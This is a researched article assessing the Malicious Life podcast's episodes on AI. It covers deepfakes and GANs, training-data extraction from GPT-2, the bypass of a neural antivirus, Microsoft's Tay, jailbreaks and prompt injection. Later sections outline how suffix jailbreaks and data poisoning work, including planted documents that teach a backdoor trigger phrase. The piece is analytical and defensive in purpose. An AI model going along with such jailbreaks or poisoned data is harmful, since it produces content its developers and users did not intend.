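# Ran Levi's "Malicious Life" podcast on AI, machine learning and cybersecurity

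## What is "Malicious Life", and which of its episodes are about AI?

Malicious Life is an English-language podcast about the history of cybersecurity. Its host is Ran Levi, an Israeli author and podcaster. The security software company Cybereason sponsors and produces it. Most episodes tell the story of a single hack, criminal or piece of malware (software written to do harm). Subjects have included the Morris worm, the Equifax data breach, the Silk Road drug market and the Y2K bug. Hackers, investigators and security researchers appear as guests.

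In December 2025, Apple's podcast directory listed 265 episodes of Malicious Life from 2017 to 2024. The last was the second half of a story about the hacker Andrew Auernheimer, known as "weev". Podurama, another directory, dates it to 10 December 2024, and a year later no new episode had appeared. The show's website numbers its episodes seven lower than the directories do, so its episode 257 is Podurama's 264. The episode numbers given here are the website's.

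Malicious Life alternates between scripted stories and short interviews called "B-sides". Levi explained why in an early 2021 episode on the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email servers. He thought a scripted story was the best way to explain a complicated technical subject, but good stories take time to research and write, and the show kept missing the news, so he brought back the B-side. The episodes on AI are all scripted. Their guests therefore speak in short extracts, sometimes with cuts within a single answer, and the narrator usually explains the technique and draws the moral.

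### Ran Levi

Levi, born in 1975, studied electrical engineering at the Technion in Haifa and worked as an electronics engineer and programmer for several Israeli technology companies. In 2007 he started "Making History", a Hebrew podcast that had passed 16 million downloads by November 2023, according to his biography on the Malicious Life website. He co-founded the podcast company PI Media and has written three books in Hebrew: one on perpetual motion machines, one that covers the sciences in short chapters, and "Battle of Minds", a history of computer malware. In a 2024 talk to listeners in New York, he traced the origins of "Malicious Life" to his time as a ship's captain in the Israeli Navy.

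Levi is an engineer who became a popular historian. He knows computer viruses well and has explained technical subjects to lay audiences for many years, but his biography mentions no research in machine learning. He relies on his guests and his reading for that subject.

### The episodes on AI

Six of Malicious Life's 265 episodes are mainly about AI. *GAN and Deep Fakes, Part 1* (2019) opened a two-part story on deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings faked with a neural network. Two single episodes followed, one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay and one titled "Hacking Language Models". After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the show returned to AI with *Is Generative AI Dangerous?* (2023) and a sequel about defences, "Can We Stop the AI Cyber Threat?".

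| No. | Date | Title | Guests, with their posts at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 19 December 2019 | GAN and Deep Fakes, Part 1 | Yonatan Perry, head of data science at Cybereason | How neural networks learned to make convincing fakes |
| 68 | January 2020 | Deep Fakes, Part 2: Man Vs. Machine | George Williams, director of data science at the chip company GSI Technology; Alex Comerford, data scientist; Jonathan Saunders, doctoral student in neuroscience, University of Oregon | Harm from deepfakes, and ways to detect them |
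| 144 | 2021 | Tay: A Teenage Bot Gone Rogue | None | Microsoft's 2016 Twitter chatbot and its racist posts |
| 184 | Second half of 2022 | Hacking Language Models | Eric Wallace, doctoral student, University of California, Berkeley | Recovering private training data from a language model |
| 222 | 22 August 2023 | Is Generative AI Dangerous? | Gil Gekker, security researcher at Check Point; Sahar Abdelnabi, doctoral candidate at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security; Briland Hitaj, computer scientist at SRI International; Fernando Perez-Cruz, deputy executive director of the Swiss Data Science Center; Ben Sawyer, professor at the University of Central Florida; Matthew Canham, chief executive of the consultancy Beyond Layer 7 | Attacks that use AI systems, and attacks on them |
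| 223 | September 2023 | Can We Stop the AI Cyber Threat? | The same six, and Roger Anderson, telephone engineer at Kaiser Permanente and maker of the "Jolly Roger" bots | Defences, including AI that wastes scammers' time |

The date of episode 184 is an estimate. In the episode, Levi refers to the publicity around LaMDA, a Google language model that made headlines in June 2022, but does not mention ChatGPT, which came out that November.

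A few other episodes touch on AI indirectly. The Malicious Life episode list for 2021 includes one on Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to police forces, and a two-part debate on whether police should use such software at all. Face recognition runs on neural networks, but judging by their titles, these episodes focused on privacy and policing. "The Nigerian Prince", from May 2024, is a history of the advance-fee scam. According to the summary on Cybereason's *Podcasts* page, it also discusses whether AI will make such scams more dangerous or, counterintuitively, work against the scammers' interests.

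### Whose words are they?

Levi reads the narration but does not write all of it. In his biography for the fifth-anniversary special of Malicious Life, senior producer Nate Nelson described his role on the show as "I write and produce", and the special's description includes a joke about the weird names he keeps slipping into the scripts. When Levi announced his 2024 talk, he wrote about how "me and Nate craft the stories". None of the six AI episodes has a writer's credit, so the only evidence of who wrote them is in the scripts themselves.

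That evidence is good for the two deepfake episodes, and the opinions in them are Levi's. In the first script, the narrator talks about his brother, an animator who worked on "Game of Thrones", and about his cat Nachos, whom he cannot draw. In the second, Levi says that a listener's message reached him "as I was writing this episode", and he himself questions the three guests, whom he had met at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas.

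It is harder to tell whether Levi or Nelson wrote the later scripts. The Malicious Life episode on Tay has no guests or personal asides that would point to either man, and "Hacking Language Models" leaves out the interviewer's questions. In the August 2023 episode, Nelson asks Canham and Sawyer about the worst case. Its narration also imagines that "Nate Nelson could send me an email" containing malicious instructions, a line that Levi could have written about his producer or Nelson about himself. Nelson probably wrote at least part of the 2023 scripts, since he did some of the interviewing and calls himself the show's writer, but that is a guess. Narration from 2021 onwards can safely be quoted as something Levi said on air, though it is less reliable as evidence of what he personally believed.

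### What the sponsor sells

Cybereason's products monitor an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. On the show, Perry, its head of data science, mentions his work on the company's "next-gen Antivirus", which uses machine learning to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. A company that sells such products benefits when listeners worry about new threats and doubt their old defences.

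The interest shows most plainly outside the AI episodes. In the Exchange B-side, Nelson interviewed Israel Barak, Cybereason's own chief information security officer and a regular on the show. Barak concluded that traditional anti-malware and lists of known threats were not enough, and that organisations should adopt "strong behavior analytics", meaning software that looks for abnormal behaviour on a system. He named the product categories, among them EDR (endpoint detection and response), which is what his employer sells. The advice may well have been sound, since the Exchange attackers had worked for about two months without any warning from commercial threat intelligence. It was still a vendor's advice. Cybereason also ran a promotion for its material on the cost of ransomware above the transcript of Malicious Life's *Can We Stop the AI Cyber Threat?*

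There is much less of this in the AI episodes. Perry is the only Cybereason employee in the six, and he was the sceptic in the first, where he thought that applying the new deepfake techniques to malware was "a bit far off". Gekker worked for Check Point, a competitor. No guest recommends a Cybereason product. The sponsorship still leaves an incentive to make threats sound large, since a cybersecurity company has no reason to object, but this incentive is hard to measure.

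### Neural networks, weights and training

Nearly everything in these episodes depends on one kind of program. A neural network consists of many small units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a number that belongs to the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes the total on in slightly altered form. The multipliers are the weights. For three inputs the arithmetic of one unit is

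output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number, and f is a simple rule such as "replace anything negative with zero". Engineers call the weights and the b's together the network's parameters. One unit can do very little, but millions of them in layers can turn the brightness values of a photograph into a verdict on whether it contains a face.

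A neural network's weights start out random, and training sets them. Levi explained the process in 2019 with the example of detecting faces. A developer feeds the network many thousands of pictures, and whenever it misses a face or finds one that isn't there, a procedure called backpropagation strengthens some connections and weakens others. This explanation is right in outline, with two harmless simplifications. Backpropagation works out for every weight whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error, and training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This happens after right answers too, because a network that is 60% sure of a face can still move closer to 100%. Levi also has the information "bounce around" between the neurons, but in the usual image network it travels one way, from input to output.

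A trained network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about what the network will do. Anyone who has the list can also continue the training with new examples for a particular job, which is called fine-tuning. In the September 2023 Malicious Life episode, the narrator puts an everyday network at 10,000 or 100,000 parameters and "GPT" at over a billion. The second figure is true but a large understatement, since OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020.

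### Language models, and the episode about hacking them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word. Wallace, the guest of the 2022 Malicious Life episode, gave the show's fullest account of how one works. The model has a dictionary that gives each word a vector, a row of perhaps a thousand numbers that somehow represents the word's meaning. (Real models mostly use pieces of words, but they work the same way.) Through a great deal of multiplication, the network combines the vectors of all the words so far into a single vector, its estimate of what comes next. It then compares this vector with every entry in the dictionary and gives closer matches higher scores. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, usually by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, so if "cat" scores 3 and "hello" scores 0, "cat" is about 20 times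 as likely. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is also how it writes a poem or a computer program.

Training works as it did for the face detector. The developer gathers text from the web, hundreds of gigabytes according to Wallace, and repeatedly runs the model on it, adjusting the weights so that the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. For a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the developer then trains the model further to answer questions helpfully and refuse certain requests.

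Wallace was on the show because this procedure has a side effect that attackers can exploit. The model becomes better at predicting the documents it trained on than other documents. In the milder form of attack, called membership inference, the attacker already has a document and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. Levi's dismissal of this in his narration as hard to use maliciously seems too quick. Wallace himself compared it to checking whether a particular person is in a medical database, and if the database holds only patients with one disease, finding the person there reveals their diagnosis.

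The attack that Wallace and his colleagues built goes further, since the attacker doesn't need a document to start from. Their target was GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They first had it generate a huge number of texts; Wallace used 10 million web pages as an illustrative figure. Most of these texts were invented, but a small fraction repeated training data word for word. To find that fraction, the researchers measured how well GPT-2 and a second, independent language model predicted each text. They needed the second model because some text, such as a string of clichés, is easy for any model to predict. If GPT-2 predicts a text very well and the other model predicts it badly, GPT-2 has probably memorized it.

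With this method they recovered between a few hundred and a thousand passages of training data. Wallace attributed the limit to the small scale of the test and thought the method could recover tens of thousands of documents or more. The leak is less serious than it sounds because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on text that was already public. Still, Levi says the researchers were surprised to find bank details and passwords in that text. Wallace worried more about models trained on emails or health records, where the same method would expose information that had never been public.

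The attack works only if the attacker can generate text freely and see some measure of how confident the model is in its words. Wallace pointed out that Google Translate returns only its best translation and no score, which might not be enough for the attack. Levi ended the episode with his own speculation that a model able to hold a near-perfect conversation might also notice when somebody is manipulating it, so the best protection could be to make the next generation of models "vigilant".

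## What did the show say about deepfakes, and was it right?

The two deepfake episodes came out around the New Year of 2020, two years after an anonymous Reddit user coined the word. Levi opened with the scene in "Forrest Gump" for which a big effects studio recreated President Kennedy. He compared it with a newer clip in which Sylvester Stallone plays Arnold Schwarzenegger's part in "Terminator 2", which one YouTube user had made in a few days with free software. Levi said an amateur could suddenly do a film studio's work because of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to make fakes and the other to spot them. He explained GANs well but credited them with too much, and some of the figures and cases he cited differ from the original reports.

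### The counterfeiter and the police investigator

Levi introduced GANs by explaining the difference between recognising a thing and drawing it. A glimpse of a tail and whiskers is enough to recognise a cat, but to draw one you need to know how long the tail is and where the whiskers go. Neural networks had the same trouble, and the faces they generated came out smudged or distorted. According to Levi, the researcher Ian Goodfellow thought of GANs as a remedy in a pub in 2014, went home and built one in under an hour.

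The first Malicious Life episode on deepfakes compares one network to a counterfeiter and the other to a police investigator. The counterfeiter turns a random number, the seed, into a picture of a face. The investigator gets this picture and a real photograph and has to tell which is which. If it spots the fake, the system adjusts the counterfeiter's weights, and if it misses the fake, the system adjusts the investigator's weights. After many thousands of rounds, the investigator is right only half the time, and the developer discards it and keeps the counterfeiter.

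The analogy comes from the original paper. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared their two networks to counterfeiters and police, and then defined the contest mathematically. The discriminator D looks at an image x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z). Both networks play for a single quantity:

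V = average of ln D(x) over real images + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over fakes

Training pushes the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it by making better fakes. If a nearly perfect discriminator gives every real photograph 0.99 and every fake 0.01, then V = ln 0.99 + ln 0.99 ≈ −0.02, just below its maximum of zero.

How far down can it go? For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

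D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

where the two p's measure how common an image like x is among the real images and among the fakes. A face that is three times as common among the real ones should score 0.75. If the generator produces every sort of face exactly as often as it occurs in reality, the two p's are equal and every image scores 0.5. At that point V = ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −1.386, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can push the best discriminator any lower. Levi's coin toss is therefore the correct end point. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, however, and the paper offers no guarantee that real ones get there.

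Levi's description of the training is less accurate. He says the developer first trains each network separately, because it would be silly to start with a counterfeiter (the generator) who had never seen a banknote. Goodfellow and colleagues did start with an untrained generator. They trained both networks together, alternating one step for the discriminator with one for the generator, regardless of which had won the round. Starting with an expert discriminator can actually hinder training. If it rejects every fake with near certainty, the formula gives the generator almost no information about which small changes would help. To address this, the paper trained the generator on a slightly different formula with the same end point. Some later kinds of GAN do begin with separate training, and Levi may have had one of those in mind.

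He also said the faces in the 2014 paper were significantly better than any a neural network had made before. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they made "no claim" that their samples were better, only that they were competitive. An older method scored slightly higher on their collection of faces, 2,110 against 2,057 for theirs, though they considered the measure rough.

### Did GANs make the first deepfakes?

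Levi said that in late 2017 "this technology", meaning the GAN, became available to the public, and that a flood of face-swapped pornography followed. But the software that spread from Reddit probably relied on a simpler design, the autoencoder, which has no investigator. One network, the encoder, learns to reduce a picture of a face to a short list of numbers that capture its pose and expression. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to rebuild faces from these lists. To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame of the first person and passes the numbers to the second person's decoder, which draws the second person with the first one's expression.

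A review by the Berkeley forensics expert Hany Farid, *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes* (2022), is consistent with this. It names four free face-swapping programs, only one of which has "GAN" in its name. Farid classes the well-known fake of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, as a lip-sync fake rather than a face swap. The method he describes for lip-sync fakes doesn't use a GAN. A neural network learns which mouth shapes go with which sounds, and the program blends matching mouths from real footage into the video. His main example for voices is WaveNet, a network that generates a recording one sample at a time, predicting each sample from the ones before it.

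GANs did excel at still portraits of people who don't exist. The website ThisPersonDoesNotExist used one called StyleGAN2, and Levi's second episode gives a good example of the website's abuse. Sarah Thompson, a listener who worked for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, had written to him about hundreds of fake Facebook profiles that promoted pro-Trump stories and used portraits from ThisPersonDoesNotExist.

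In 2022 Farid still called the GAN "arguably the most common" technique for generating images. Diffusion models were overtaking it that year, in products such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. To build one, a developer adds noise to real pictures and trains a network to remove it a little at a time. The trained network can start with pure noise and a written description, and remove noise until a new picture is left. Diffusion models train more reliably than GANs and follow written instructions well. Most of today's image and video generators use them or similar methods.

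Levi was right that fakes had become easier to make, but he exaggerated when he said that a 14-year-old could now make one more or less at the touch of a button. His own guests were more careful in their slides, heading one "Good deep fakes are HARD!" and the next, about generic fakes, "EASY and FUN!" (Williams, Comerford and Saunders, 2019, *Detecting Deep Fakes With Mice*). A convincing synthetic Obama had required 17 hours of footage and about two weeks of training on an ordinary processor.

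### Passwords and malware

Levi cited two papers to show what GANs might do in cybersecurity. In one, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained a generator to make pictures in which hidden data, such as malicious code, was harder for scanners to find. In the other, according to Levi, a GAN guessed passwords "18 to 24 percent better" than the best existing tools. He said this was because its creativity let it think more like people.

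That paper is *PassGAN* (2017). Its authors include Briland Hitaj and Fernando Perez-Cruz, who discussed a different project on the show in 2023, when neither they nor the narrator mentioned the connection. Levi gave the right number but described the wrong comparison. The gain of 18% to 24% came from adding PassGAN's guesses to those of HashCat, a standard cracking program that uses hand-written rules, and comparing the total with HashCat alone, according to the original sentence quoted in Threatpost's *Deep-Learning PassGAN Tool Improves Password Guessing*. By the time of Levi's episode, the PassGAN researchers had raised the figure to between 51% and 73%, still for the combination.

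On its own, PassGAN was much less efficient than HashCat. The researchers trained it on leaked passwords from the website RockYou and tested it on almost two million others from the same leak. HashCat's best set of rules found 630,068 of them with about 360 million guesses. PassGAN needed about 5 billion guesses, 14 times as many, to find the same number. But it kept finding new passwords after HashCat's rules had run out, which is why combining the two worked.

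Specialists noticed the weakness at once. Matt (2017), a password cracker writing on a mailing list of the security project Openwall, called PassGAN's results "very poor" and complained that the researchers hadn't tried combining HashCat's rules with anything but PassGAN, when any second method might have helped. He recommended an older neural network from Carnegie Mellon University. The later version of the paper supports him on efficiency, since PassGAN needed about eight times as many guesses to match that network. Language models have since overtaken GANs at guessing passwords too. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, reports that PassGPT, a model with GPT-2's design, recovered 41.9% of its test passwords, against 23.3% for the best GANs.

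For malware, Levi turned to Cybereason's Yonatan Perry, who thought training against an opponent came naturally to anyone in security. When a program learns to recognise cats, he said, the cats don't try to disguise themselves as dogs, but malware does try to disguise itself. His doubts were about the labels and data a GAN needs. A discriminator needs correctly labelled examples, but nobody has a clear definition of "malicious", and each vendor defines it differently. Good data is also scarce. In principle, a generator could wrap a harmful program in layers until antivirus software let it through, and defenders could use the same generator to train better antivirus, but Perry considered this "a bit far off".

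In July 2019, five months before the episode, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed that a simple addition to a malicious file could make Cylance, an antivirus product built on a neural network, classify it as harmless, while the file still worked as before. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the method succeeded on about 85% of the files tested according to the researchers, and 50% according to Cylance's own tests. The center judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Cylance sent out a patch within days, but the center expected no easy solution for this class of weakness and thought that the product almost certainly had other features that an attacker could exploit.

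In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) faulted Skylight for publishing without warning Cylance first, but accepted the finding. Perry was probably right about GANs. But the episode left out a larger danger, that somebody would systematically fool a neural network that guards computers, which had already happened by simpler means. The subject would have been awkward for the show, because its sponsor sells antivirus software that also relies on machine learning.

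### Who gets hurt

Early in the second Malicious Life episode on deepfakes, Levi imagined disasters they might cause. In 2016 a man fired a rifle in a Washington pizzeria because of a false story about a child-abuse ring run by Democrats, and Levi asked what might have happened if a video of Hillary Clinton had accompanied the story. He then imagined a fake clip of a police officer executing a black teenager appearing during the 2014 riots in Ferguson, Missouri. He said people would realise within hours that it was fake, but that could be too late, and a similar clip on election day might change the result.

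Besides these thought experiments, the episode describes one victim in detail, the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub. In 2018 she spoke up for the family of a murdered Muslim girl, and Hindu politicians attacked her for it. Fake screenshots of her messages appeared first, then a pornographic video with her face on another woman's body. By Levi's account, people shared it tens of millions of times. Strangers sent her abuse, someone published her phone number, and she was hospitalized with palpitations. When she went to the police, the officers played the video in front of her. She wrote in the Huffington Post, "You could see the smirks on their faces."

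Levi concluded from all these cases that software to detect fakes is urgently needed. The riot supports his conclusion because speed matters there, but Ayyub's case hardly does. The woman in the video was about ten years younger than Ayyub and had straight hair, while Ayyub's is curly. Anyone who knew Ayyub could see that the video was fake, yet it humiliated her no less. A detector would have helped her only if the platforms had used it to block the video.

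Levi's other real case came much later, in the August 2023 Malicious Life episode. The narrator said that in March 2019 a managing director at "a German energy company" sent more than $240,000 to Hungary because his boss, Johannes, had told him to by phone, and that an attacker had cloned the boss's voice. But the victim ran a British firm whose parent company was German, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), and the caller imitated the head of the parent. The caller phoned three times. In the second call he claimed that the parent had already repaid the €220,000, and in the third he asked for more. By then the victim was suspicious, since no repayment had arrived and the call came from an Austrian number.

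The show presented the use of AI in this story as a fact, but it is an inference. The insurer, Euler Hermes, believed that the thieves had used commercial voice software, and its fraud expert tried such a product on his own voice and found the result realistic. But nobody had recorded the call and the insurer didn't know which software it was, according to the Daily Herald's *An AI first*, a reprint of a Washington Post story. The main evidence is that the victim recognised his boss's accent and intonation over the phone, which a good human mimic could perhaps have imitated. Voice cloning is still a plausible explanation, because the security company Symantec told the Post of three similar frauds, one of which cost millions.

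Near the end of the second episode, Levi said that technology is "just a tool" and that it is up to us to use it well. This overlooks the toolmakers, who decide what to build and whom to give it to. Levi's guest Alex Comerford named Lyrebird as a service that could copy anyone's voice from a couple of minutes of audio. Lyrebird defended its wide release by arguing that others would have built the same thing, perhaps with worse intentions. The Daily Herald story contrasts this with the view of a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, who wanted developers to be more careful about what they release. Levi's "us" also seems too vague, since by his own account of the Reddit forum, the first popular use of the technique was pornography of women who had not agreed to it.

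### Spotting a fake

Some early deepfakes could be recognized by flaws in the eyes. Thompson caught the Facebook profiles because ThisPersonDoesNotExist put the eyes in the same place in every portrait. In June 2018, researchers at the University at Albany found that people in fake videos rarely blinked. Levi attributed this to training photographs that mostly showed open eyes, since people don't keep pictures of themselves with their eyes shut. *Playing Offense And Defense With Deepfakes* (Price, 2019) listed blinking, pulse and breathing among the bodily signals that a detector could check. Levi said that deepfake software had fixed the blinking within three months, which made the detection tool useless, but he gave no source for this.

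He argued from this that every new detector may make the fakes better by serving as one more discriminator, since a GAN's generator improves because the discriminator keeps detecting its fakes. George Williams, one of the three researchers Levi had met at Black Hat, agreed that beating a detector was "very trivial". The forger adds the detector's output to the score that the network trains to improve. This works well if the forger has a copy of the detector. If a platform keeps its detector private, the forger learns at most which uploads it blocked, and only slowly. The argument also doesn't show that detection must eventually fail. The formula for the best discriminator implies that some detector beats guessing as long as fakes differ from real images at all.

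Williams, Comerford and Jonathan Saunders hoped to use mice to get out of this race. People listening to speech discard most of the acoustic detail to catch the words, so they may also miss the small errors in a synthetic voice. Mice don't understand the words, and Saunders called them an acoustic "blank slate" that might notice those errors.

By 2019, the mice had learned to tell "b" from "g". A mouse poked its nose into a port to hear a syllable, then went left for "g" or right for "b", and got water if it was correct. It then did the same with 180 recordings that included new voices and vowels. The mice were right up to 80% of the time, according to Trust Radio's *In fighting deep fakes, mice may be great listeners*, a repost of a BBC story. None of this involved fake speech. In the abstract for their talk, Williams and Comerford (2019) promised to compare mice, people and two kinds of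 software on real and fake recordings, but the slides have scores only for people (88%) and machines (92%). Training mice on fakes appears there as something that "could inform better detection algorithms".

Levi was fair about this and told listeners that the key word was "hope". No test of mice on fake speech seems to have followed. *JSaunders CV* lists later papers by Saunders on a low-cost ventilator and on posture tracking, and the University of Oregon's research on how mice hear speech continued as ordinary neuroscience. The episode skipped a more practical result in the slides. The team first tried using a GAN's discriminator as a detector, but it failed on fakes from other sources. A statistical test of how the frequencies in a voice relate to one another did much better, with 95% accuracy on 1,800 samples.

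People do worse than that on recent voices. Lancaster University's *Speech editions*, an online test, had 1,681 scored responses by July 2026. On average, people judged 10.5 of 15 recordings correctly, or 70%, where guessing would give 7.5. The 88% in the 2019 slides came from different recordings, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the decline, though one would expect a decline as synthetic voices improve. Practice doesn't seem to help much. Neuroscience News' *Deepfake Detection* described an experiment in March 2026 in which a short training session changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but barely improved their answers. That gives Saunders's theory some support, since the brain apparently picks up a difference that the listener can't use.

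Detection software can score very well on the kind of fake it was trained on, but it is "always vulnerable" to a new method of generation, in the words of the 2019 slides. Forensic laboratories, which have to convince a court, still lack robust ways to detect cloned voices, especially across accents, according to the 2026 study *forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*.

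Levi also proposed proving that real pictures are real. A chip in every camera would compute a hash of each image, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, so that Facebook could detect the tampering. He thought the technology was easy but that manufacturers would be hard to persuade. A hash alone is not enough, because a forger can compute one for a fake too. The camera also has to sign the hash with a secret key, and the file needs a record of legitimate edits, since even cropping a picture changes its hash.

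Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others have built roughly this. In 2021 they founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes a standard for such signed records. Leica sold the first camera to use the standard in 2023, and Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google have since added it to some cameras and phones. Most pictures online still carry no such record, so the lack of one isn't evidence that a picture is fake.

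## How can an AI system be attacked, according to the show?

"Malicious Life" covers criminals using AI against people in its deepfake episodes, but it has also described attacks on AI systems themselves. In its accounts, internet trolls corrupted a Microsoft chatbot, one research team covertly gave instructions to a search assistant through a web page, and another hid malware in a neural network's weights. The show explained these attacks better than it named them. Its most confident forecast, that ChatGPT would "only become more resilient", was half right.

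### How trolls corrupted Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to the chatbot's website, quoted by Snopes, Microsoft built it from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The website also carried the promise that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). In that time, it denied the Holocaust and joined in the harassment of the video game critic Anita Sarkeesian.

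In the Malicious Life episode on Tay, Levi says that an anonymous user of the message board 8chan invited others to help "educate" the bot. The trolls who answered found a "repeat after me" function that made Tay repeat anything they wrote. According to Levi, Tay never stopped training and so also "absorbed everything it repeated". This would explain why it made offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. For example, when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that "it was made up".

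MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI, gives the same account, describing a feedback loop in which the trolls skewed Tay's data until it repeated their language to innocent users. Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability it doesn't describe, and mentions neither the repeat function nor 8chan. The most likely explanation is that Tay kept learning from its users, but the apology doesn't confirm this.

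Levi got some details wrong. He said it took 16 hours for a significant share of Tay's tweets to turn racist or misogynistic, but Microsoft had taken Tay offline by then, and the trouble started well before that. (The 2023 episode shortens the time to "minutes".) The first shutdown was also not the "eternal sleep" he described. Microsoft accidentally switched the bot back on about a week later, and Tay spammed its followers until Microsoft took it down again.

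Levi also dated Tay's successor, Zo, to March 2016, the month of the scandal. Microsoft released Zo on the messaging service Kik on 5 December 2016, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn’t always make sense* (2016).

Levi offered four rules from the consultant Christopher Gilbert as a defence: define what the chatbot is for, separate what it can do from what it should do, be transparent, and give users a way to reach a human. This is reasonable advice for a company's help desk, but it wouldn't have stopped the trolls. A rule against updating the weights on strangers' messages without checking them first would have stopped the feedback loop, and today's chatbots mostly follow it. ChatGPT's weights stay fixed while people talk to it. OpenAI may use conversations in later training, but it can filter them first.

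### Is AI a mirror?

Levi then asked whether an ethical chatbot is possible. He argued that chatbots learn from human language, which carries prejudice. If a newspaper writes that white people "attacked" someone but black people were "aggressive", a model trained on it picks up a judgement of character, even if every report is accurate. He cited a study in which researchers at Stanford and McMaster universities gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" and got a violent continuation two times out of three.

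A developer can block sensitive subjects, as Microsoft did with Zo. Levi objected that this would reveal the machine in a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a computer and has to tell which is which. A completely unbiased speaker wouldn't seem human either, since people are biased. He concluded that AI is "a sort of a mirror" and that if we dislike what we see in it, "we only have ourselves to blame".

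Four years later, language models passed the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they did so only 36% of the time.

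OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 to refuse hateful requests, and this didn't reveal that it was a bot. A bot mostly needs to sound casual to pass as human, though Levi seems to have assumed that it must also share our prejudices. Plenty of people won't discuss politics with a stranger. Zo's refusal, as reported by Fortune (2016), was "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss", which a person could easily have written. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was unbiased, because nobody measured that, so Levi's point that models absorb prejudice from the text they are trained on still stands.

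The mirror is a weaker idea because it leaves out the people who build the system. Two years before Levi's episode, New America argued that Tay was a mirror of sorts, but that the image was "profoundly mediated" by Microsoft's choices. Microsoft had prepared safe answers about Eric Garner, who died after a police officer put him in a chokehold, but had evidently not done enough about the Holocaust. It also chose to release a bot that learned from strangers on a site known for harassment. The GPT-3 study supports this view, finding that adding a few positive words about Muslims to the prompt cut violent continuations from about 66% to 20%.

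Blocking subjects is also a design choice, and Microsoft made it badly with its chatbot Zo. Zo avoided any mention of the Middle East or the Quran but would talk about Christianity, so the blocklist was itself biased. It also did not always work. In 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed reporter during a chat about healthcare that the Quran was very violent.

Levi's counterexample was XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, which had about 40 million users by the time of the apology. He said it had never shown "any racist or controversial tendencies", and suggested that trolls were unlikely to organise under Chinese censorship. But in 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging service after the bot reportedly told users that its "China dream" was to go to America.

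### Jailbreak, prompt injection or data poisoning?

The narrator of the August 2023 Malicious Life episode defined prompt injection as tricking a language model into doing "something it isn't supposed to." He applied the term to Gil Gekker's success in coaxing ChatGPT to write the parts of a cyberattack, then said that Microsoft "brought prompt injection to the world" with Tay. This broad definition covers attacks that have different causes and need different remedies.

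Gekker's method was closer to a jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. In the same episode, Ben Sawyer described a stronger version, in which the attacker adds a string of text after the request and the model continues as if it had already agreed to help. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model.

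The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for a problem in applications built on language models. These applications combine the developer's instructions with text from somebody else, which can override the instructions. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the attack direct if the user supplies the text and indirect if a third party plants it. NIST also treats jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as overlapping kinds of attack by a system's own user, so the show's loose usage is defensible for Gekker.

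NIST lists the chatbot Tay as the first real-world example of a poisoning attack, which corrupts a model through the data it learns from. The damage is in the weights, so it affects every later user, including those who ask innocent questions. Better refusals won't repair it, so the developer has to clean the data and retrain the model, or go back to an older copy. The only part of the Tay affair that resembles a prompt attack is when users dictated text to the bot with "repeat after me", before it had learned anything from that text.

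Poisoning is still possible even though chatbots no longer learn live, because developers train them on text from the open web. MITRE records an exercise in which researchers bought expired web addresses used in a large training set, which would have let them replace the pages there. They found that corrupting 0.01% of the data could be enough to poison a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents only taught the models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase, and the study left open whether so few documents could teach something more dangerous.

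### Why a model obeys a web page

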